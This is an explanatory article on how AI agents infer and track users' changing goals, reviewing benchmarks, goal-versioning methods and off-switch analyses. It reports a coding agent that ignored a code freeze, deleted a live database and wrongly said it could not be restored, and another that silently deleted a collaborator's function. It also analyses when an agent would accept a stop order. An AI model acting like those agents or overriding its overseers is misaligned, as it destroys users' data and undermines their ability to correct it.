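The test of sensitivity to assumptions fits the theory well. The value of deleting depends heavily on what the manager wants, but in the original example the value of archiving doesn't, so the agent can archive without asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

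Both companies leave the model to judge how much risk is acceptable. Neither text includes anything like the 93.3% threshold, and a manager could hardly provide the payoffs needed to calculate one. Both texts also describe intended behaviour, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude's actual behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes without his permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

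Lemkin's overall goal may have been unclear in places, but he had clearly told the agent to freeze all changes until he allowed them, and it didn't comply. Treating every change as forbidden until the user allows it, or asking first, would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had followed that rule more reliably than it followed the freeze.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on a development copy can misread or ignore its instructions without destroying the live data.

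## How well do current agents follow goals that change as they work?

Current agents usually remember what a user has told them, but in most conversation tests they do worse when the goal changes partway through than when they get the final goal at the start. An agent can forget something the user said, keep using information the user has replaced, or fail to correct work it did under the old goal. Suppose the manager tells the agent on the shared drive to archive files more than one year old, then changes the limit to two years. The agent might forget the limit, keep archiving 18-month-old files, or adopt the new limit without restoring those it has already archived.

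### Instructions spread over several messages

Researchers first measured this problem with goals that stayed the same but arrived over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message.

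The 15 models scored 39% lower on average than with the whole instruction. When they got the same pieces in a single list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models mostly became less consistent. Scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

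The models tended to guess the missing facts, give a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even when it was wrong. Laban and colleagues did not tell the models that more information was coming, because real users rarely announce it. The models may have answered early because they expected no clarification.

Later research suggests that developers can fix much of this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75–100% of the loss on maths problems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most were still less accurate when the question came in pieces, but at least one kept nearly all its accuracy.

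### Reveals, revisions and switches compared

Tack and colleagues tested goals that change as well as goals that come in pieces. To reuse existing tasks with known answers, they made the original task the user's final goal and worked backwards to write the earlier messages. If the original task is to find a restaurant in Brooklyn, the simulated user might first ask for one in New York and then revise the location. The user can also switch from a related task, such as finding a place for an appointment, or hold back a detail and reveal it later. By the last message, the user's goal matches the original task, so the original answer check still applies.

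Each conversation in the main test had two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The table shows accuracy when the whole task was given at once, then accuracy when the task changed during the conversation.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Code repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
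| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

The maths result is the most reliable, because GPT 5.5 got 37 fewer of the 200 problems right. Its drop on code repairs was only three tasks out of 50.

Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero on code repairs. These zeros are poor evidence that the models misunderstood the user, because each agent could make only 100 tool calls per message and several, including GPT 5.1, used them all. Most of their calls searched or read files, and fewer than four in 100 edited or ran code. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 72% and 76%. The other models might also have scored well above zero with more calls.

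The next table shows how each kind of change affected GPT 5.5.

| Changes in the conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Code repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Switches hurt performance most in maths and database queries, while reveals hurt it most in web search. Oddly, two reveals hurt web search more than all six changes together. With only 100 questions, some of that difference may be chance.

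Models sometimes lose track of the task after a switch. After each message in maths conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. Models also did worse if the user revealed or revised something after a switch, because they then had to combine details from before the switch with newer ones.

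Real conversations could be harder than these, because the simulated users signalled many changes with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which real users may not do. They could also be easier, because someone who switches tasks will often open a new conversation. The answer check covers only the final task, so it doesn't count any harm the agent did earlier in the conversation.

### Forgetting compared with using outdated information

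A conversation with many changes is also long, so a model might fail simply because it forgets. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this with IntentFlux, a benchmark in which simulated users replace some requirements and withdraw others. For comparison, they wrote conversations with the same number of messages in which the user states the final goal at the start and then only confirms that nothing has changed.

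The average score was 0.778 when the model got the goal in a single message, 0.734 in the long conversation without changes, and 0.469 in the conversation with changes. Length alone explains only about a seventh of the loss. Outdated information may not account for all of the remaining loss, because the conversations with changes also spread the final goal over many messages.

All eight models in the study fully solved 58–64% of tasks when they got the final goal directly, but only 18–26% in the conversations with the most changes. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

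When the user withdrew a requirement, the models often left it out of the answer. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. For example, if the manager changed the age limit for archiving, an agent on the shared drive might change the size limit instead.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that remembering details was the easier part. It tested nine models on 490 scenarios with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. The models passed 43–60% of the scenarios overall, but results varied widely by scenario type.

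| What the model has to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Keep many changing details straight | 92% |
| Notice that requirements conflict | 57% |
| Put a firm rule above a preference | 57% |
| Return to an unresolved decision when the user moves on to practical details | 25% |
| Object when a request has grown beyond the user's means | 25% |

In one scenario, a beginner wants help with an Excel inventory tracker. Over several messages, the user asks for barcode scanning, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting, then requests a timeline to build it all within a couple of months. To pass, the model must point out that this is now a large software project and reject the timeline. In the example, the model recognised the complexity but still provided a plan.

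The two lowest scores suggest that models comply too readily, not that they fail to follow changed goals. They come from scenarios in which the model should question the latest message, whereas in Tack and colleagues' test it should always do what the latest message asks. The scores also depend on the researchers' views of what a good assistant would do, although reviewers accepted 87% of a sample of 100 scenarios as plausible, solvable and fairly scored.

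When Chen and colleagues took scenarios that a model consistently failed and put all the user's information into one message, the model passed a substantial share of them. In scenarios where the user kept asking for more, models often noticed the limits early but gradually gave way.

### Revisions during web tasks

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduced a test in which users add to, revise or retract their goals while an agent is working on a long web task. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 181 tasks in which each revision comes after the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the first list of flights. This makes the agents easier to compare, because they work at different speeds. On a typical task, the timing of the first revision differed between agents by 36 percentage points of the run.

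Some revisions add a requirement, such as nonstop flights only. Others replace one, as when a user who wanted a daytime flight asks for an overnight one. A third kind depends on what the agent finds. For example, the user may accept overnight flights if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

| Model | Met every requirement | Average share of requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.1% | 70% | 43 |
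| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5% | 74% | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 39.2% | 60% | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68% | 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 60% | 25 |

DeepSeek's narrow lead deserves some caution, because the researchers also used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge the results.

The revisions may not be the main reason these success rates are low. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents 30 of the tasks with all the requirements at the start. Compared with those runs, adding the requirements gradually improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8 Flash did better with gradual requirements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse. The tasks are hard either way, because they have seven requirements on average and an agent fails if it misses one. The comparison covered only revisions that add requirements, so it doesn't show how much replacing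 a requirement harms performance.

Agents reacted appropriately right after about two thirds of the revisions, but these reactions only weakly predicted the final result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash eventually satisfied 68% of the requirements in revisions it had reacted to appropriately and 64% of those in the other revisions. In one failure, an agent correctly worked out that a condition made a cheaper option acceptable but chose a more expensive one.

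### Keeping and correcting finished work

On coding tasks, models did better when they received requirements gradually than when they received them all at the start. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks from 34 software repositories in the FeatureLoop benchmark. In one task, the user of a drawing program asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then for connecting lines that move when someone drags a shape. Later requests add to the earlier ones and never cancel them.

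| How the user gives the requirements | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| Gradually | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| Gradually, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

This is compatible with the results from conversations. When requirements arrive gradually, a coding agent gets a new round of work for each request and can concentrate on one feature at a time. The test also skips later requests that the software already satisfies, so the agent learns something from each message about what is still missing.

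The agents' main difficulty was meeting all the requirements at once. When a request contained new information, they built the new feature correctly on the first try 77% of the time. But 11% of the requirements they had met at one stage failed a later check. If a stage failed, the agent got up to two reports of what was wrong, and only 15% of failed stages then became fully correct. Even when an agent fixed the reported fault, another requirement was still unmet 21% of the time.

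Poor testing was a common cause of failure. In 75% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent had not tested the feature as a user would use it. For example, an internal function might pass its test while the live program was still running the old code.

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports heavier losses. Over eight messages with changing requirements, six models lost some previously correct behaviour on 40–73% of tasks, and they rarely restored it later in the conversation. This figure counts tasks with any loss, so it isn't directly comparable with FeatureLoop's 11% of individual requirements. Some of the models were also small and older, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

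An agent can also damage other people's work while adapting to a change. *SWE-Shift* (2026) describes a case in which a collaborator added a function to a project while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it while finishing the fix. All 39 original tests passed because none covered the collaborator's function.

### Restating the current goal

If models lose track of the goal, restating it may help. The table compares several ways of doing this, and the last column shows how much of the lost performance each one recovered.

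| Test | Remedy | Whole goal at start | No remedy | With remedy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o | Repeat all earlier details in every message | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 18% |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o | Repeat all details once at the end | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 52% |
| Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5, database queries with two switches | State the true current goal in every message | 80 | 65 | 75 | 67% |
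| IntentFlux, Qwen3.5-122B | A model works out and states the current goal | 77.8 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 24% |
| IntentFlux, Qwen3.5-122B | State the true current goal at the end | 77.8 | 36.7 | 54.9 | 44% |

Restating the goal helped in all these tests, but even a completely correct restatement did not remove all of the loss. In the IntentFlux test, over half of the loss remained. The old conversation was still in the model's input, so outdated requests and its own earlier answers could still influence it.

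Summarising the conversation is less reliable. In the IntentFlux test, two common summarising methods scored 35.4 and 39.2, compared with 36.7 for no summary. A summary may contain both the old value and the new one, so the model still has to work out which applies. StateForge, in the fourth row of the table, removes requirements that the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on them. This makes sense, but the evidence that it works better than a simple recap is weak. When Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler recap methods as many model calls and as much text as StateForge, they found no clear difference.

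Reminders help less when the model already knows what the user wants. In a test on 200 TurnFlow scenarios, visible summaries, self-correction and instructions to track the user's situation helped some models, but none raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

A user who only wants an answer can start a new conversation with the complete request. But if an agent has already done part of a task, starting over may lose useful work. DynaRev tested several responses to a revision, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

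| What happens when the user revises the goal | Average share of requirements met | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues as before | 65% | 50 |
| Agent gets one rewritten instruction and continues | 72% | 45 |
| Agent loses its history but keeps the browser as it is | 65% | 54 |
| Agent loses its history and gets a rewritten instruction | 66% | 53 |
| Agent starts again in a new browser | 59% | 60 |
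| Agent starts again with a rewritten instruction | 53% | 62 |

The best approach was to combine all the instructions into one up-to-date version and let the agent continue from where it was. Resetting the browser worked worst because the agent had to repeat earlier steps and sometimes ran out of its 100 allowed steps.

### Saving versions of the goal and the work

Restating the goal doesn't show an agent which parts of its work are still usable. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GITHARNESS*, address this with a system modelled on Git, the software programmers use to save and restore versions of their code. After each successful round of work, GitHarness saves the user's full requirements together with a copy of the work that met them. When a new message arrives, it proceeds as follows:

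1. A language model looks through the saved versions, writes out everything the user now wants, and picks the most suitable version to start from.
2. If a saved version already meets the new requirements, the system returns it unchanged.
3. If a version is partly suitable, the agent copies it and changes only what the new requirements affect.
4. If no version is suitable, the agent starts again from nothing.

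Suppose a user asks for a report, then asks for a section on costs, and later withdraws the second request. If nothing else has changed, the system can return the version from before the section was added. An agent that kept editing the current version might delete the section but leave its figures in the summary.

Yang and colleagues tested this with seven-message conversations. The table shows success rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash in one of the three agent systems they used.

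| Method | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Code repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 75% | 71% | 37% | 67% |
| Restart with the current requirements | 76% | 72% | 45% | 68% |
| GitHarness | 94% | 78% | 58% | 74% |

Across two models, three agent systems and five kinds of task, GitHarness did better than continuing as before in all 30 comparisons. In one of these systems, it used 74% fewer tokens on code repairs than continuing as before, because the agent repeated less work. The advantage lasted in 30-message conversations that mixed several tasks, where GitHarness solved 84% of the maths problems, compared with 62% for continuing as before and 78% for the best alternative.

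The researchers measured how much the choice of version matters by forcing the system to start from the latest one every time. Success on code repairs fell from 74% to 44%. Simply continuing achieved 67%, so the restriction must have caused other problems too, and the drop overstates the benefit of choosing a version. Yang and colleagues also built the test conversations themselves, and some of their simulated users return to earlier decisions, which suits a system of saved versions. They acknowledge that the system can misread ambiguous requests, and that restoring a good version doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the unaffected parts alone.

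RepoMAS, Song and colleagues' system, applies a similar idea to requirements that the agents must discover themselves. Several language-model agents share a written description of the task. When one of them finds a missing requirement or a conflict, it records the problem. The system then revises the description and repeats only the work the revision affects.

Song and colleagues tested RepoMAS on ProgSpec, their set of 270 tasks with incomplete requests. The scoring weights a requirement that typically emerges during the work three times as heavily as one stated in the request. RepoMAS scored 44.7 out of 100, compared with 38.3 for a single model and 42.9 for the best of seven other multi-agent systems. Removing any one of its four main components reduced its score to between 30 and 33, below the single model's score. All these systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores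 are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Restoring a saved version doesn't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email, so the agent has to deal with those separately. In another SWE-Shift case, GPT-5.6 Sol had already caused an effect outside the project when it received a cancellation. The agent compensated for that effect, but the project files still failed the final check.

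## What if nobody has yet thought of the true goal?

If the true goal may be one that nobody has thought of, the agent should keep "none of these" among the possibilities it considers and show the principal quick early versions of the work to react to. The agent's list of possible objectives may leave out what the principal wants, or the principal may still be working that out. Most of the methods described so far assume that neither is the case.

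### Confidence in a wrong objective

Suppose the manager wants help clearing out the shared drive. The agent considers two objectives, removing large files and removing old ones, and gives each a probability of 50%. But she wants the confidential files gone because an outside contractor will soon have access to the drive. Most of those files are small and recent.

The agent watches her decide whether to keep or delete ten files. Suppose each decision has a 10% chance if she cares about size and a 20% chance if she cares about age. Each decision then doubles the odds in favour of age, so after ten they are 1,024 to 1. The agent is 99.9% sure that she wants old files removed, even though most of the files she deleted were recent.

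Neither listed objective explains what she did. If she cared about age, the chance of these ten decisions would be about one in ten million. If she cared about confidentiality and acted on it 90% of the time, the chance would be about one in three. But Bayesian updating rescales the probabilities of the listed objectives to add up to 100%, so a bad explanation gets the highest probability if the other listed ones are worse.

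The agent can't correct this by asking questions chosen to distinguish between the listed objectives. If it asks whether large files or old files should go first, either answer would support a wrong objective. A question about confidential files would help, but both listed objectives imply that confidentiality doesn't matter. The agent therefore expects the same answer under each and calculates that the question has no value.

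### Noticing that nothing on the list fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot estimate how well its list explains a person's behaviour. They use a common model of human choice:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(u))

Here u is what the person does, C_θ(u) is how bad that would be under objective θ, and β is how closely she follows the objective. If β is 0, she acts at random. Designers usually fix β in advance, but this robot learns it together with θ. If β is low for every objective on the list, either the person is careless or she wants something that isn't on the list.

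On the shared drive, a β of 0 gives each keep-or-delete decision a 50% chance. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% probability that the manager's decisions have nothing to do with size or age. After the same ten decisions, that probability rises to 99.5%. The agent still doesn't know that she cares about confidentiality, but it has a reason to ask her an open question.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position could stop and ask, or could ignore the input and carry on. Ignoring it makes sense if someone bumps into a robot arm, but a manager who deletes ten files probably meant to.

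In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list of possible objectives covered moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right objective. When they kept it away from their own bodies, an objective that was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every listed objective.

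The method was less reliable in two other cases. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. When people tried to keep the cup near the table, they lowered it gradually instead of at once, so a single demonstration fitted that objective poorly even though it was on the robot's list. Combining all 12 demonstrations helped in both cases.

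In a later study, another 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. The robot changed its estimate of the objective by

θ_new = θ_old − α p ΔΦ

where ΔΦ is how much the push changed the things the robot keeps track of, α is the learning rate, and p is the probability that the push was about one of those things. A conventional robot assumes that p is 1. When people corrected something the robot didn't know about, such as the angle of the cup, estimating p brought its movements significantly closer to what they wanted. When the robot did know about it, there was no significant difference. Estimating p doesn't teach the robot the missing objective, but it stops the robot from learning a false one.

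Adding more objectives to the list does not remove the problem. Bobu and colleagues point out that a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong objective that fits any one action. The robot then needs many varied observations before it can tell that nothing on the list fits them all.

### When two sources of evidence disagree

Conflicting evidence is another sign that some assumption is wrong. In an example from *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Alice says she wants avocado toast but has nearly always chosen cake. She may only say it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. An agent that trusts only her words or only her habits will be sure which food she wants, despite the conflict.

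Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources, as Bayes' rule normally requires, can produce nonsense. Suppose her words make toast almost 99% likely, pasta 1% and cake 0.001%, while her habits make cake almost 99% likely, pasta 1% and toast 0.001%. If the agent considered all three equally likely beforehand, it ends up 83% sure that she wants pasta.

The paper recommends retreating to a broader belief that covers both sources and the compromises between them. Suppose an assistant has to book Alice a flight. She asked for the shortest one but usually buys cheap tickets. The paper represents her request as a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and her habits as a penalty of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour.

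| Flight | Score based on her request | Score based on her habits | Best choice if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | Under $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | Over $3 |

Alice's request implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, but her habits imply about 11 cents. A common method is to add the two reward functions, which implies $1 an hour, so the assistant picks the $2 flight with no doubt that it is right. Under the broader belief, any of the four flights could be right, so the assistant should check with Alice before booking.

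A broader belief is more likely to include the true objective, but it gives the agent less guidance. In the paper's kitchen example, one source gives cake 3 points and toast none, the other gives toast 3 and cake none, and both give pasta 1. If at least one source is right about what Alice wants most, she wants cake or toast, and the agent should start on the dough that both require. If each source could be wrong about any single dish, both high scores might be errors, so Alice might want pasta and the agent should save the flour. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which kind of error is more likely.

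The paper's main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates how an agent would behave under each source. It then mixes the two behaviours in random proportions and searches for reward functions that would explain the mixtures. In theory, following any of these reward functions is at least as good for Alice as following the worse of the two sources. A variant, MIRD-IF, also combines the sources feature by feature. This covers the possibility of pasta and every trade-off between money and time, but gives the agent less guidance. Neither method would help if Alice mainly wanted to land before noon, because neither source includes arrival times.

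### Proposing goals during a conversation

A language model can add to the list of possible goals while it talks to the user. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) call this setting an open-universe assistance game in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. This game replaces the single hidden θ of the standard game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change, and the reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied. For example, a user might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and add "no dairy" after the agent asks a question.

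Nobody can solve this game exactly, so Ma and colleagues built an approximate method called GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue). As the conversation proceeds, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some the user hasn't mentioned, and removes sets that no longer fit. It then compares pairs of sets and judges which better represents what the user wants. A clear win earns two points, and a clear loss counts as two points against. If the two are equally plausible, each gets one winning point, and if they are equally implausible, each gets one losing point. The score of a set is

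(wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

The agent acts on sets that score at least 0.85 if the estimate is precise enough, and it can ask about the rest. Three clear wins and no losses give a score of 7/8, which is enough.

A candidate gets as much credit for beating three bad candidates as for beating three good ones, so GOOD could make the same mistake as the agent on the shared drive. As safeguards, the model can judge both sets in a pair implausible, and the list always includes a placeholder for some other, undefined goal.

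Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was certain to be among the candidates, the model picked it every time with pairwise comparison and 56–63% of the time with simpler prompts. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, it was right 33% of the time with pairwise comparison, about the same as with the other methods. Good ranking therefore helped little without a good list of candidates. But the questions had fixed answers, so they are only a rough substitute for people's goals.

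In the main tests, the agent shopped for groceries, controlled a simulated household robot or wrote code for simulated users. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat the agents without a list of goals in every area, at a slightly higher cost per round. A language model gave those scores, but people also rated some of the results from an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the table shows their average ratings.

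| Method | Shopping basket | Shopping conversation | Robot's actions | Robot's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no list of goals | 65% | 69% | 44% | 67% |
| GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 75% | 76% | 63% | 87% |
| GOOD, model simply picks the likeliest set | 77% | 72% | 62% | 89% |

The two versions of GOOD did about equally well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping an explicit list rather than from calculating probabilities. The simulated users had complete written profiles from the start; one, for example, was allergic to nuts and loved lemon drizzle cake. The tests therefore measure how well an agent uncovers existing wishes, although the model also allows for wishes that change.

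Later researchers have looked for clues beyond the conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) introduces BALI, which uses a person's actions to resolve ambiguities in what they have said. It did significantly better than GOOD when the goals were open-ended. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a language model gets a robot's partial list of goals and a human's plan for the robot, and must name the missing goals. A plan can contain steps that the stated goals don't explain. For example, if the manager's plan ended with a check on who could still open each folder, that would be evidence that she cared about more than old files. However, the prompt in these tests includes a warning that the list may be incomplete, and an ordinary agent would have to recognize this without one.

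### Principals who are still learning what they want

Even a perfect list doesn't help much if the principal doesn't yet know which objective is hers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case, which Hadfield-Menell illustrated with a person who had never tasted tea or coffee. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines.

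In each round, the person asks for one of N options, based on what she has enjoyed so far. The robot sees her request and provides that option or a different one. She then finds out how much she likes it, but the robot doesn't, so it can learn about her tastes only from her requests.

If the person already knows her tastes and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most often. The total loss from wrong choices then stays finite, however long she and the robot interact. This rule can fail if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that she likes coffee moderately well, and she would enjoy four cups of tea out of five. If her first cup of tea is a bad one, she may ask only for coffee from then on, and the robot may never serve tea again.

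Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help a person whose most frequent request is the option that has pleased her most on average. The robot should keep trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise give her the one she has requested most. She then experiences options she would have neglected, and her occasional mistakes have less effect. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

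A person who is good at finding out what she likes isn't necessarily easier to help. Someone who repeats her last choice if she enjoyed it, and otherwise switches at random, will keep making poor choices at a fixed rate on her own. But a robot that chooses for her can tell from each request whether she liked the last thing it gave her, so it can choose as well as if it observed her enjoyment directly.

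Chan and colleagues also calculate how much the requests must reveal. If the robot's chance of choosing wrongly in round t is at most f(t), her requests up to then must contain at least

(1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 64 options and a 10% chance of error, that is 4.4 bits. If each request shows only whether she liked the last item, it carries at most one bit, so the robot needs at least five rounds.

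They tested this with simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. Each round earned a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the person chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
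| Each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating a learner as someone with settled tastes usually did more harm than not helping at all. In a related test, for three of the five kinds of learner, a robot that made this mistake had a worse estimate of the person's tastes after seeing five choices than before seeing any. Assuming that the learner usually picks the best option so far was a safer default and improved the results of all four imperfect learners.

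In another version, the robot had to decide in each round whether to choose for the person or watch her choose. It learned to give her a range of options first, then watch what she picked, and finally give her what seemed to be her favourite.

### Cheap first versions

An agent can do something similar by showing the principal a draft. Ma and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic for the view that people construct their preferences while being asked about them. If so, an agent can ask a question too early, before the principal has an answer.

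Suppose the manager wants the shared drive reorganised, either by client or by year. The right arrangement is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. If she chooses before seeing either, she picks the right one 60% of the time, for an expected value of 6. If the agent first shows her a mock-up of each, she picks the right one 90% of the time, for an expected value of 9. The mock-ups are worth making if together they cost less than 3.

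The drafts can be that easy to make if the agent builds them from shortcuts and leaves the files where they are. Moving thousands of files twice would take longer and could break colleagues' links. Chan and colleagues' model leaves out this danger, because every option remains available in every round. The people in it were also simulated, so it supports showing drafts in theory but doesn't measure how much drafts help real principals.

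Under this model, at least one version of the draft should differ from what the manager would have requested, since she may never try that option otherwise. The agent should also ask what she would keep and what she would change, because it learns little from a plain yes or no. It must also be willing to discard the draft, unlike the language models in Laban and colleagues' tests, which kept relying on their early answers.

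A draft also lets the principal mention things the agent never thought to ask about. If the agent shows the manager a list of the old files it plans to delete, she may notice that last month's salary spreadsheet isn't on it and explain about the contractor.

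## Will the agent accept later instructions, and could it steer them?

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept later instructions, because it can learn about the goal from them. That reason weakens as the agent learns more and disappears once the agent trusts its own judgement more than the principal's. Some ways of learning a goal also reward the agent for influencing the instructions it gets.

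Suppose the agent on the shared drive is about to delete the old project files when the manager tells it to stop. It has the access rights to delete them anyway. Whether it stops depends on what it would gain by letting her decide.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a human and a robot that has an off switch. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human. It is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to her, U. It can act at once without consulting her, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

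Suppose the human never makes a mistake, so she allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other options. Its advantage over the better of them is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and it should wait.

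*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob can be more confident that Alice wants the booking, and asking raises the average value only slightly, from 40 to 40.5.

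The robot must treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If it regarded the switch as a random event, waiting would give it a mixture of U and 0, which is never worth more than the larger of the two. A robot already certain of U has nothing to learn from her either, so it waits only if it is sure she will decide correctly.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let Hᵢ be the possible states of the world, E_k the possible observations, and uᵢⱼ the utility of action j in state i. Then

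Σ_k maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(E_k | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σ_k Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(E_k | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

On the left, the person picks the best action after each observation, like the informed government in the forest example, while on the right she picks one action for all observations, like the uninformed government. The left side is therefore always at least as large as the right, and it is larger if some observation would change her choice. So a question never has negative value before the agent subtracts the burden of asking it. Torsell adds that Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had found similar arguments decades before Good.

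Good's theorem applies to information that the agent can use as it likes. An agent that lets the human decide gives up that freedom, because it has to stop when she tells it to, even if it thinks she is wrong. Losing that freedom matters unless she is always right.

### How often the human can be wrong

Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent believes with probability p that the action is good. The human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the agent defers, it gains 10 when a good action goes ahead and loses 10 when a bad one does, so deferring is worth

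10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

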